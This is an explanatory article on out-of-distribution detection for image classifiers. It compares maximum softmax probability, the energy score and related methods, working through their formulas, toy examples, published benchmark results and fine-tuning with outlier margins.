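# Energy scores, ODIN and OpenMax: how three methods detect out-of-distribution images

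## What an out-of-distribution detector has to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong with the data used to train a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, these are pictures that belong to none of the classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. An ordinary classifier will label a selfie as one of its food classes. Ideally, the system would instead reject the selfie or pass it to a person.

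A detector usually computes one score per image and compares it with a cut-off to decide whether to accept or reject the image. OpenMax (2015), ODIN (2017) and the energy score (2020) are three well-known ways to compute this score. All three are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a finished classifier without changing its training. This matters in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, retraining a production system can be prohibitively expensive.

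### Why a classifier always names a class

A network for K classes ends in K numbers, the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + ... + exp(f_K))

where f_i is the logit of class i. The results are positive and add to 1, and the classifier names the class with the largest. This arithmetic leaves no room for an answer outside the list. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, show a picture of rocks that a network with 1,000 classes labelled as a baseball. Some class had to win.

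The softmax probability of the winning class is not reliably low for out-of-distribution images, so a cut-off on it can miss them. K equal logits would give every class a probability of 1/K, but the exponential grows so fast that near-ties are rare. A logit lead of 3 makes the leading class about 20 times as probable as the runner-up, and a lead of 6 makes it about 400 times as probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the winning digit's probability averaged 91%.

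*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a network's confidence need not fall as inputs become less like its training data. The paper studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network is piecewise linear, so an input that keeps moving away from the training data in one direction eventually enters a region where every logit changes in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the logits then almost always keep widening, and the top probability approaches 1. The result does not settle what happens with real photographs, which cannot move arbitrarily far because pixel values have a fixed range.

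A softmax probability is best read as the probability that an image shows a particular class, given that it shows one of the K classes. The calculation does not include the possibility that the image shows none of them.

### Which images count as outsiders

Images that belong to the training classes and resemble the training set are in-distribution (ID). "Distribution" could cover more than class, since a blurred dog also differs from the sharp dogs in a training set. Yang and colleagues therefore separate covariate shift, a change in how images look, from semantic shift, the appearance of new classes. They say mainstream out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deals with semantic shift, so the blurred dog still counts as ID. They allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want to reject anything unlike the training scans.

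*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, formally defines "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Roughly, a distribution is OOD if some regions hold nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. The paper's example is a picture of a car, which is OOD relative to a collection of labelled animal pictures.

Near-OOD images, which resemble the training images, are much harder to detect than far-OOD images, which plainly differ from them. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and truck. For this dataset, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from two other collections of everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, and use digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD images. They removed 1,203 pictures from one of the near-OOD collections because the content overlapped with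 CIFAR's classes. A detector should accept a picture of a dog, for example, even if it comes from another dataset.

For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, they could not sort the out-of-distribution datasets by meaning, so they measured how well existing detectors did on each one and labeled the difficult ones near-OOD. This is reasonable, but it partly guarantees the finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet.

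A neighbouring field, open-set recognition, works on almost the same problem. Its classifiers must name the right class for images of known classes and reject images of unknown ones, and researchers judge them on both together. An OOD detector should not damage classification either, but researchers score its accept-or-reject decisions separately. In the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), the unknown test images for open-set recognition come from held-back classes of a single dataset, while those for OOD detection come from other datasets. Yang and colleagues add that open-set recognition discourages training on extra data, which OOD detection permits.

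Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition are nearly the same task. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark, using one metric for all, and found that a method that does well on one kind tends to do well on the other. However, the two fields report different metrics. Open-set papers report accuracy on the known classes, recall on those classes at a fixed rate of wrongly accepted outsiders, or the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OpenMax comes from the open-set tradition, and Bendale and Boult gave its results as F-measures, in which a true positive is an image of a known class that the system also labels correctly. These results therefore can't be compared directly with the detection rates in the ODIN and energy papers.

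### From a score to a decision

If higher scores mean "more like the training data", the detector rejects images that score below a cut-off. The cut-off is usually set using only ID images, which helps because nobody knows in advance which OOD images will appear. For example, 1,000 ID images held out from training can be sorted from highest score to lowest, with the cut-off placed just below the 950th score. The detector then accepts 95% of ID images and wrongly rejects 5%.

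If 330 of 1,000 OOD images score above the same cut-off, the detector wrongly accepts 33% of them. This share is the FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, with ID images as the positives. Lower is better, and a detector that scored images at random would get 95%.

FPR95 describes a detector at a single cut-off, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all cut-offs. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two OOD images score 0.97 and 0.60. The ID image scores higher in four of the six ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the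 scores, so a score can do well without being a probability or lying between 0 and 1.

AUROC and FPR95 don't measure what fraction of a detector's rejections are correct in use, because that depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 33%. It rejects 67 of the 100 OOD images, but also 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 images, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportions.

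Papers also differ on which group they count as "positive". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) count ID images as positive in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, the source of the energy score. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for this choice, although Hendrycks and Gimpel treat ID images as positive in their image experiments and report only the precision-recall figures both ways.

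AUROC is the same whichever class is labelled positive, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs of ID and OOD images are ranked correctly. FPR95 does change. With OOD as the positive class, it is the share of ID images the detector rejects when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of OOD images. For the detector above, catching 950 of the 1,000 OOD images might mean rejecting 420 of the 1,000 ID images. Its FPR95 would then be 42% with OOD as the positive class, compared with 33% with ID as the positive class.

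### The baseline: maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is one that every classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest class probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and accepted an image when it was high:

MSP = max(p_1, ..., p_K)

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" argues that the highest class probability is a bad measure of confidence but still a useful way to rank images. Noise can get a probability of 91%. Letters in various typefaces got an average of 92% from the digit classifier, which taken literally would mean that nearly all of them were digits. Real digits tended to score higher still, so the AUROC for telling them from letters was 85%. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, it was 95%.

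The method needs no extra data or tuning, and it became the standard comparison for later detectors. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as still "nontrivial to surpass". In one of Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD tests, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, it outperformed OpenMax, ODIN and the energy score.

A year earlier, Bendale and Boult had raised a principled objection to any cut-off on softmax probabilities, including this one. Such a cut-off rejects uncertain predictions, but in their experience only a small fraction of images from unknown classes produce them. A familiar image can also produce an uncertain prediction if it falls between two classes, which *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) identifies as a problem for MSP wherever classes are similar or overlap. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to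 find ID images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. It works for that too, which is a strength of the baseline but also suggests that the score mixes doubt between classes with unfamiliarity.

### Two images that the baseline ranks wrongly

An invented classifier with four classes illustrates the problem. Image A is in-distribution (ID) and shows a dog that looks rather like a cat. Image B is out-of-distribution (OOD) and shows none of the four classes.

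| | Dog | Cat | Truck | Ship | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (ID) | 9 | 6 | −7 | −8 | 0.953 |
| Image B (OOD) | 5 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.996 |

For image A, the exponentials of the first two logits are about 8,103 and 403, and the other two are negligible, so the dog class gets a probability of 8,103 / 8,506 = 0.953. For image B, the exponentials are about 148.4, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so the dog class gets 148.4 / 149.05 = 0.996. Image B, the outsider, scores higher than image A, the real dog, so any cut-off that accepts the dog also accepts the outsider. A cut-off of 0.97 accepts only the outsider.

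This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 4 to each of image B's logits would give 9, 3, 2 and 2 and leave the probabilities unchanged. Image B has the higher MSP score because its top logit exceeds the next by 6, while image A's exceeds the next by 3. The absolute values of the top logits, 9 for image A and 5 for image B, don't affect MSP.

Made-up numbers can show that this happens, but not how often. The energy paper has a real example that comes close. Liu and colleagues ran one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number through a network trained on CIFAR-10, and got maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. The CIFAR-10 image scored higher, as it should, but only by 0.01.

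The simplest fix is to skip the softmax and use the maximum logit as the score, which ranks image A (9) above image B (5). *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends it as the new baseline for classifiers with many classes. The fix helps only if real out-of-distribution images have lower logits, as image B does, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues found that the feature vector from which the last layer computes the logits tends to have a larger norm for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones.

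### What each method needs

The three methods start from the same logits but need different amounts of computation. A forward pass runs an image through the network once. A backward pass computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and it takes about as long as a forward pass, or longer.

The energy score is computed from the logits, so it needs only the forward pass that classifies the image. ODIN needs a forward pass to find the predicted class, a backward pass to compute how to change the pixels, and a second forward pass to score the changed image. OpenMax needs one forward pass for each new image, but it also requires running the training set through the network beforehand and storing a summary of each class.

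| Method | Work per image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | One forward pass | None |
| Energy score | One forward pass | None |
| ODIN | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Choice of a temperature and a perturbation size; Liang and colleagues tuned both on 1,000 held-out OOD images for each test set |
| OpenMax | One forward pass | Class averages and fitted distance distributions, collected once from correctly classified training images; Bendale and Boult suggest tuning its settings on training images plus a sample of unknown ones |

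## The energy score: one number from all the logits

The energy score needs only the logits, which makes it the easiest of the three methods to take apart. Liu and colleagues define it as

E(x) = −T log(exp(f_1/T) + exp(f_2/T) + ... + exp(f_K/T))

where f_1 to f_K are the logits for image x, log is the natural logarithm, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user picks. At T = 1, the value they recommend, the sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, so every classifier already computes it.

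The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are more probable than high-energy ones. In machine learning, an energy-based model gives each input a single number, low for inputs like the training data and high for others. Large logits make the sum large and the energy low. Liu and colleagues use −E as the detection score so that a high score means "familiar", and they accept an image when −E is above a cut-off. Some papers drop the minus sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), for example, uses "energy" for the positive quantity, so familiar images have high energy.

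In the invented example, image A (the dog that looks somewhat like a cat) has logits 9, 6, −7 and −8. Their exponentials add up to about 8,506.5, and the log of that sum, −E, is 9.05. Image B, the outsider, has logits 5, −1, −2 and −2, whose exponentials add up to about 149.05, so its −E is 5.00. Any cut-off between the two values accepts the dog and rejects the outsider, whereas the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gave the outsider the higher score.

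### Why MSP misses the gap

Taking the log of MSP turns the division in the softmax into a subtraction, and at T = 1 the log of the summed exponentials is −E:

log MSP = maximum logit + E

For image A this gives 9 − 9.049 = −0.049, and for image B, 5 − 5.004 = −0.004. Exponentiating these values gives the maximum softmax probabilities, 0.953 and 0.996.

In-distribution (ID) images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower E, so these differences largely cancel when the two terms are added. From image B to image A, the maximum logit rises by 4 and E falls by 4.04. Either term alone separates the images easily, but their sum differs by only 0.04, and in the wrong direction, because it depends only on how close the other logits are to the maximum.

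The real pair of images mentioned earlier had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Liu and colleagues report a −E of 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number. Both MSP and −E put this pair in the right order, and a detector uses only the order, so the wider gap in −E isn't evidence of better detection. Stretching the MSP scale would also widen its gap. The energy score is better only if it puts more pairs in the right order across whole datasets.

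By the same formula, the house number's maximum logit must have been about 7.11 + log 0.99 = 7.10, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair about as well as the energy score did.

### How close the energy score is to the maximum logit

That is no accident. The sum of the exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, and at most K times that term, where K is the number of classes. Taking logs at T = 1 gives

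maximum logit ≤ −E ≤ maximum logit + log K

Log K is 1.39 with four classes, 2.30 with 10, 4.61 with 100 and 6.91 with 1,000. If the maximum logits of two images differ by more than log K, the energy score must rank the images in the same order as the maximum logit does. The maximum logits of images A and B differ by 4, so the remaining logits could not have reversed their order.

In practice −E usually sits near the bottom of this range, because reaching the top would take a K-way tie. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the exact difference between −E and the maximum logit. At T = 1 it is

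log(1 + the sum of exp(f_i − maximum logit) over the other classes)

and it vanishes as the logits are scaled up, since scaling widens every gap. The difference is 0.049 for image A and 0.004 for image B.

These numbers equal −log MSP, because rearranging the earlier formula gives −E = maximum logit − log MSP. The less confident the classifier is, the more the energy score adds to the maximum logit. An image whose probability is split evenly between two classes scores 0.69 (log 2) higher than an image with the same maximum logit and no serious runner-up. This seems backwards, because MSP treats low confidence as a sign of an outsider. The addition makes some sense for an image like the dog, where the classifier is uncertain only because two of the known classes look alike. But it also raises the score of any outsider that weakly resembles many classes.

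Which effect matters more seems to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also describes the other logits as counting towards an image being in-distribution under the energy score and against it under MSP. Of the three scores, MSP did best on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer, all standard image classifiers.

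### Why the temperature stays at 1

Raising the temperature T makes the smaller logits count more. With T in the formula, the upper bound becomes the maximum logit plus T log K, so the energy score approaches the maximum logit as T approaches 0.

When T is much larger than the logits, each f_i/T is close to zero and exp(f_i/T) is approximately 1 + f_i/T. The sum is then about K plus the sum of the logits divided by T. Taking the log and multiplying by T gives

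−E ≈ T log K + mean logit

The first term is the same for every image, so only the mean logit can separate one image from another. The mean weights every class equally, so it obscures the difference between images A and B, which was in the largest logit.

In the example both images have a mean logit of exactly 0, so the gap between them almost disappears:

| Temperature | −E, image A (ID) | −E, image B (OOD) | Gap before rounding |
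|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.05 | 5.00 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 16.54 | 14.33 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 138.92 | 138.67 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1,386.32 | 1,386.30 | 0.02 |

At T = 1,000, small differences in the mean logit decide the ranking. The small gap would do no harm by itself, because we could adjust the cut-off to fit. But adding 0.03 to each of image B's logits would put it above image A, whereas at T = 1 the same change would only narrow the gap from 4.04 to 4.01.

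Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the false positive rate rose with the temperature. They concluded that users can leave T at 1, so the score needs no tuning. The ODIN paper found that higher temperatures improved detection, but it used a softmax score.

The test started at T = 1, so it doesn't rule out lower values. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) used the energy score to spot user requests that a text classifier had no category for, and got relatively good results for T between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range probably matters little, because the energy score at T = 1 is already close to the maximum logit. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport*, a large T widens the gap between insiders' and outsiders' scores when the network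 sees outsiders during training, which concentrates the outsiders' scores near the minimum. Both cases differ from the ordinary one, in which a finished image classifier was trained only on its own classes.

### The original test

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures in 100 classes. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images came from six datasets: close-ups of textures, the house numbers of SVHN, and four collections of scenes. Two of the scene collections come from LSUN, one with the pictures cropped and the other with them shrunk.

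Each cell below gives the result for MSP first and the energy score second, in percent.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 / 52.79 | 88.50 / 85.22 | 83.29 / 79.41 | 73.34 / 76.28 |
| SVHN | 48.49 / 35.59 | 91.89 / 90.96 | 84.59 / 85.82 | 71.44 / 73.99 |
| Places365 | 59.48 / 40.14 | 88.20 / 89.89 | 82.84 / 80.56 | 73.78 / 75.44 |
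| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 / 8.26 | 95.65 / 98.35 | 66.54 / 35.32 | 83.79 / 93.53 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 / 27.58 | 91.37 / 94.24 | 82.42 / 79.47 | 75.38 / 79.23 |
| iSUN | 56.03 / 33.68 | 89.83 / 92.62 | 82.80 / 81.04 | 75.46 / 78.91 |
| Average | 51.04 / 33.01 | 90.90 / 91.88 | 80.41 / 73.60 | 75.53 / 79.56 |

The main result was that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01%. It wrongly accepted about a third fewer out-of-distribution images than MSP did. For a network trained on SVHN, the average fell from 22.52% to 13.83%.

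AUROC on CIFAR-10 improved much less, rising by only one point on average and falling on Textures and SVHN, even though FPR95 improved on both. On those two datasets, MSP must therefore do better at some cut-offs other than the one used for FPR95, most likely stricter ones that accept fewer ID images. MSP might be the better choice there for someone willing to reject, say, 30% of ID images.

On CIFAR-100, about three quarters of the drop in average FPR95 comes from one dataset, LSUN-Crop, where FPR95 fell by 31 points. Across the other five datasets, the average fell from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN FPR95 rose slightly. With either score, the detector accepts about four in five out-of-distribution images from those five datasets, which is too many for it to be much use.

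Liu and colleagues do not report the maximum logit in these comparisons, so their results show that the energy score beats MSP on these networks, but not whether combining all the logits works better than taking the largest one. A conference reviewer asked whether they had tried networks other than WideResNet, and why the averaged results had no standard deviations.

### From energy to density

Liu and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that the score follows the input's probability density, which is roughly how common similar images are in the distribution that produced the training set. Out-of-distribution images should have low density, so a score that ranked images by density would seem well suited to detecting them.

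The step from energy to density takes one formula. An energy-based model defines the density of an image as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible images, which makes the densities add up to 1. Taking logs gives

log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

Computing Z is infeasible for images, but Z is the same constant for every x, so it can't affect how the images are ranked. In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that −E is "linearly aligned" with the log of the density. They argued that log MSP isn't, because it has an extra term, the maximum logit, that varies from image to image. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) still derive the energy score from the density in this way in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

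The algebra is correct, but it defines p(x) as the density implied by the network's own energies. The same formula would turn almost any function into a density. If the average brightness of an image replaced −E, for example, the log of the resulting density would rise linearly with brightness. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to believe that p(x) resembles the density of real training images.

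### A shift that the training loss cannot detect

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can't provide that reason by itself. It is minus the log of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but raises −E by c. Adding 5 to each logit of image B, the out-of-distribution image, raises its −E from 5.00 to 10.00, which is higher than the dog image's.

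The number added to the logits can also differ from image to image. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding any function c(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) makes the same point in a proof, where −E can rise or fall without limit. For example, setting c(x) = E(x) turns the logits into log-probabilities, whose exponentials add up to 1. The classifier keeps the same predictions and loss, but every image now has an energy of 0, so the energy score can't detect out-of-distribution images.

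Before the energy score, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) described this extra degree of freedom in the logits in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They used the log of the summed exponentials as log p(x), up to a constant, and added a second term to the training loss to fit this density to the training images. To generate artificial images, their method, JEM, starts from noise or earlier artificial images and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise −E, adding a little random noise at each step. Training then raises −E on real images and lowers it on the artificial ones. This is slow and unstable, and training runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted. Liu and colleagues skip this training and compute the energy from an ordinary classifier.

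### What ordinary training does to the shift

The objection has a partial answer, but it comes from a derivation rather than an experiment and depends on how the network was trained.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit to determine how that logit should change. This gradient is the class probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the class probability for every other class. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to 0. A training step applied directly to the logits would therefore raise the correct class's logit and lower the others by the same total, which would leave the mean logit unchanged.

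Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers, plus a constant called the bias. The gradient for a class's weights is the gradient for its logit times the features. These gradients also add up to zero over the classes, so the loss doesn't change the average of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, therefore shrinks this average to zero, and the mean logit ends up nearly the same for every image. This determines c(x), because adding a different amount to each image's logits would make the mean vary too.

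With typical settings (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005), the average weight vector shrinks fairly quickly, falling to 37% of its size about every 2,000 steps, or roughly every five passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Without weight decay, the average stays at its initial value. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, break the exact cancellation.

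A constant mean logit changes how the energy score should be understood. The log-probability of each class is its logit plus E. Averaging this over the classes gives the mean logit plus E, so if the mean logit is zero,

−E = the average of −log p_i over all classes

Images A and B both have a mean logit of zero, so their energies can be calculated from their softmax probabilities alone. For the dog image, the truck and ship classes get probabilities of about one in 9 million and one in 25 million. For the outsider, the three classes other than the top one get between about one in 400 and one in 1,100. MSP uses only the highest probability, so it doesn't capture this difference. In such a network, the energy score uses the small probabilities that MSP leaves out, but it doesn't recover any information lost in the softmax.

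*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. It avoids the shift problem because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the gaps. The paper chose this score because ID images tend to have one dominant logit, while OOD images tend to have flatter logits. LogitGap is 12 for image A and 6.7 for image B, which is again the right order. It equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the maximum logit and the mean logit, so if the mean is the same for every image, it ranks images exactly as the maximum logit does.

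Fixing the mean logit over classes doesn't make the classes comparable. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get systematically larger logits than others on ID data, even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. A single cut-off on −E would then be too lenient for those classes and too strict for the rest. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID images, before computing the energy.

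### Does training lower the energy of familiar images?

In a later revision of the energy paper, Liu and colleagues leave out the equation for log p(x) and argue from the training loss instead, though they still call the score aligned with density. They note that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Since −E is close to the largest logit, which for most training images belongs to the correct class, they conclude that training lowers the energy of ID images overall.

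This holds for images that the network classifies correctly. A small gradient step on the logits changes −E in proportion to the probability of the correct class minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. This difference is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability. It is negative for an image that the network confidently misclassifies, so the step raises that image's energy.

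But this argument covers only the images the network trains on. Nothing in the loss raises the energy of out-of-distribution images, so Liu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the network to raise it. Training can even lower the energy of an out-of-distribution image that shares features with the training images, such as fur or wheels. There is therefore good reason to expect low energy on familiar images, but less reason to expect high energy on everything else.

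Far from the data, the energy can be badly wrong. The theorem by Hein and colleagues about rising confidence in ReLU networks concerns only the gaps between logits. Because the mean logit is constant, the largest logit must grow without limit if the gaps do, and −E grows with it. Without a constant mean, all the logits could fall as the gaps grew, so −E would fall too and the detector would correctly reject the input. Weight decay therefore makes this problem worse, even though it answers the first objection. −E now rises forever in almost every direction, which is impossible for a density because Z would be infinite.

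Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so Z is finite for them, and how high −E can climb has to be measured. Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. All their logits approach zero there, so −E approaches log K, and a detector can reject such inputs with a cut-off above that value.

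### When energy does match density

In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) give conditions under which the energy score is a log density. They assume that the examples of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, that all the clouds have the same shape and spread, and that all classes are equally common. The logit of each class must also equal minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance (distance measured relative to the spread of the cloud) from the input to the centre of that class. The exponential of each logit is then proportional to the density of that class, their sum is proportional to the overall density, and −E is the log density plus a constant. If some classes are more common than others, this still holds when each exponential is weighted by the frequency of its class.

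An ordinary classifier doesn't produce logits of this form. Expanding the squared distance gives a term that depends on the input but is the same for every class. The softmax cancels this shared term, and the logits without it are linear in the input, which is what a linear last layer computes. Both sets of logits give the same class probabilities and fit the training labels equally well, but only the logits that keep the shared term give an energy that matches the density.

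A case with a single input number x shows how large the difference can be. Morteza and Li use two classes centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, to illustrate the failure of MSP. The same set-up works for energy. The linear logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, and the scores come out as follows:

| Input x | Log density, up to a constant | −E from the linear logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the classes | −1.3 | −1.3 |
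| 2, the centre of a class | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 10, eight standard deviations from the nearest centre | −32.0 | 18.0 |

The point at 10 is by far the least likely under the true distribution, yet it gets by far the best energy score. The two linear logits average −2 at every x, which is the kind of constant mean that weight decay produces. Weight decay determines which shift a network ends up with, but here that shift doesn't make the energy a density.

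### Whether a better density makes a better detector

Morteza and Li turned their analysis into a detector called GEM, which applies the energy formula to Mahalanobis distances instead of logits. The distances are computed from the features just before the last layer, with class centres and spread estimated from the training images. GEM therefore models the density of the features, not the density of the images. They compared it with the published energy results on the same six OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 73.60% to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 33.01% to 37.21%, although AUROC improved from 91.88% to 93.23%.

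The gains seem to come from measuring distances between features, and probably have little to do with summing over the classes to get a proper density. An older detector that uses only the distance to the nearest class centre scored almost the same in their comparison, with an FPR95 of 57.01% on CIFAR-100 and 36.96% on CIFAR-10.

JEM is a more direct test, because its training is meant to make −E follow the density of the images. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Grathwohl and colleagues, log p(x) reached an AUROC of 67% against SVHN, 67% against CIFAR-100 and 75% against CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. MSP on the same network reached 89%, 87% and 79%. Liu and colleagues later reported 91%, 87% and 78% on the same three datasets for the energy score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

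One reviewer of the energy paper was puzzled that JEM's log p(x) works so much worse than the energy score, since it is the energy score plus a constant. The networks differ in more than one way, and JEM's training only approximates its goal, so the comparison can't settle whether the energy score works because it tracks density. But the result is hard to reconcile with that idea. A simpler explanation is that in an ordinary classifier −E is close to the maximum logit, which is high when an image has the features of a known class. A density has to account for everything that makes an image common or rare, including backgrounds and smooth patches of colour that have little to do with the class.

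Density can be a very poor detection score even when a model estimates it well. Grathwohl and colleagues also report results for Glow, a generative model that can calculate the density it assigns to any image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own pictures so consistently that its AUROC was 5%, far worse than guessing. One possible reason they mention is that the distribution may almost never produce an image with a high density if the density around that image is low. Liu and colleagues cite the same kind of failure in their revised paper as a reason not to rely on generative models. The energy score could fail in the same way if it followed input density closely, but its AUROC against the same house numbers was 91%.

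## Changing the network to widen the energy gap

Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to assign high energy to images from outside its classes. Fine-tuning can do this by training the network on such images and adjusting its weights to raise their energy. Other methods keep the weights fixed and change the network's activations for each test image, just before the energy is calculated.

### Fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers

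Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on the usual labelled training images mixed with auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images from outside the training classes. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ (L_in + L_out)

L_in = average over ID images of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]²

L_out = average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x))]²

The cross-entropy term uses only the ID images and keeps the classifier accurate. L_in penalises ID images whose energy is above the margin m_in, and L_out penalises outliers whose energy is below the margin m_out. Both penalties grow with the square of the distance from the margin. The weight λ is 0.1.

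The paper's appendix lists the best margins as m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and m_in = −27 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-100. The main text swaps the candidate ranges, with m_in between −3 and −7 and m_out between −15 and −27, which must be a mistake. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, an ID image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without any penalty, so the loss would create no gap.

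Image A, the dog, has an energy of −9.05. That is 13.95 above the CIFAR-10 margin of −23, so its penalty is 13.95², or about 195. Multiplied by 0.1, the penalty is still about 400 times the image's cross-entropy loss of 0.049. Image B, used as a training outlier, has an energy of −5.004, only 0.004 below the outlier margin of −5, so its penalty is almost zero. The house number from the earlier example, with an energy of −7.11, would get a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5.

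The simplest way to remove the dog's penalty is to add 13.95 to each of its logits, which lowers its energy to −23 and leaves its class probabilities unchanged. But adding the same amount to image B's logits would lower its energy to −18.95 and give it a penalty of about 195, so the total would not improve. To reduce the loss, the network has to raise the logits of familiar images without raising those of outliers. Cross-entropy stays the same when all of an image's logits shift equally, so in ordinary training the shift is controlled by weight decay, which holds the mean logit nearly constant. The new terms control the shift directly. The gradient of the energy with respect to each logit is minus the probability of that class. These gradients add up to −1, instead of 0 as they do for cross-entropy, so the mean logit can now differ between familiar images and outliers.

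Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin, which required only that ID images have lower energy than outliers by a fixed amount. This stabilized the difference in energy but not the energies themselves. This makes sense because adding the same constant to every image's logits doesn't change the loss.

### Results against Outlier Exposure

The main alternative was Outlier Exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that also trains on auxiliary outliers but pushes their softmax probabilities towards being equal for all classes. The two methods can treat the same image differently. The network gives image B a dog probability of 0.996, far from the Outlier Exposure target of 0.25, yet the image already meets the energy margin. An outlier with four logits of 20 would match the Outlier Exposure target exactly, but its energy of −21.4 would incur a large penalty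 under the energy loss.

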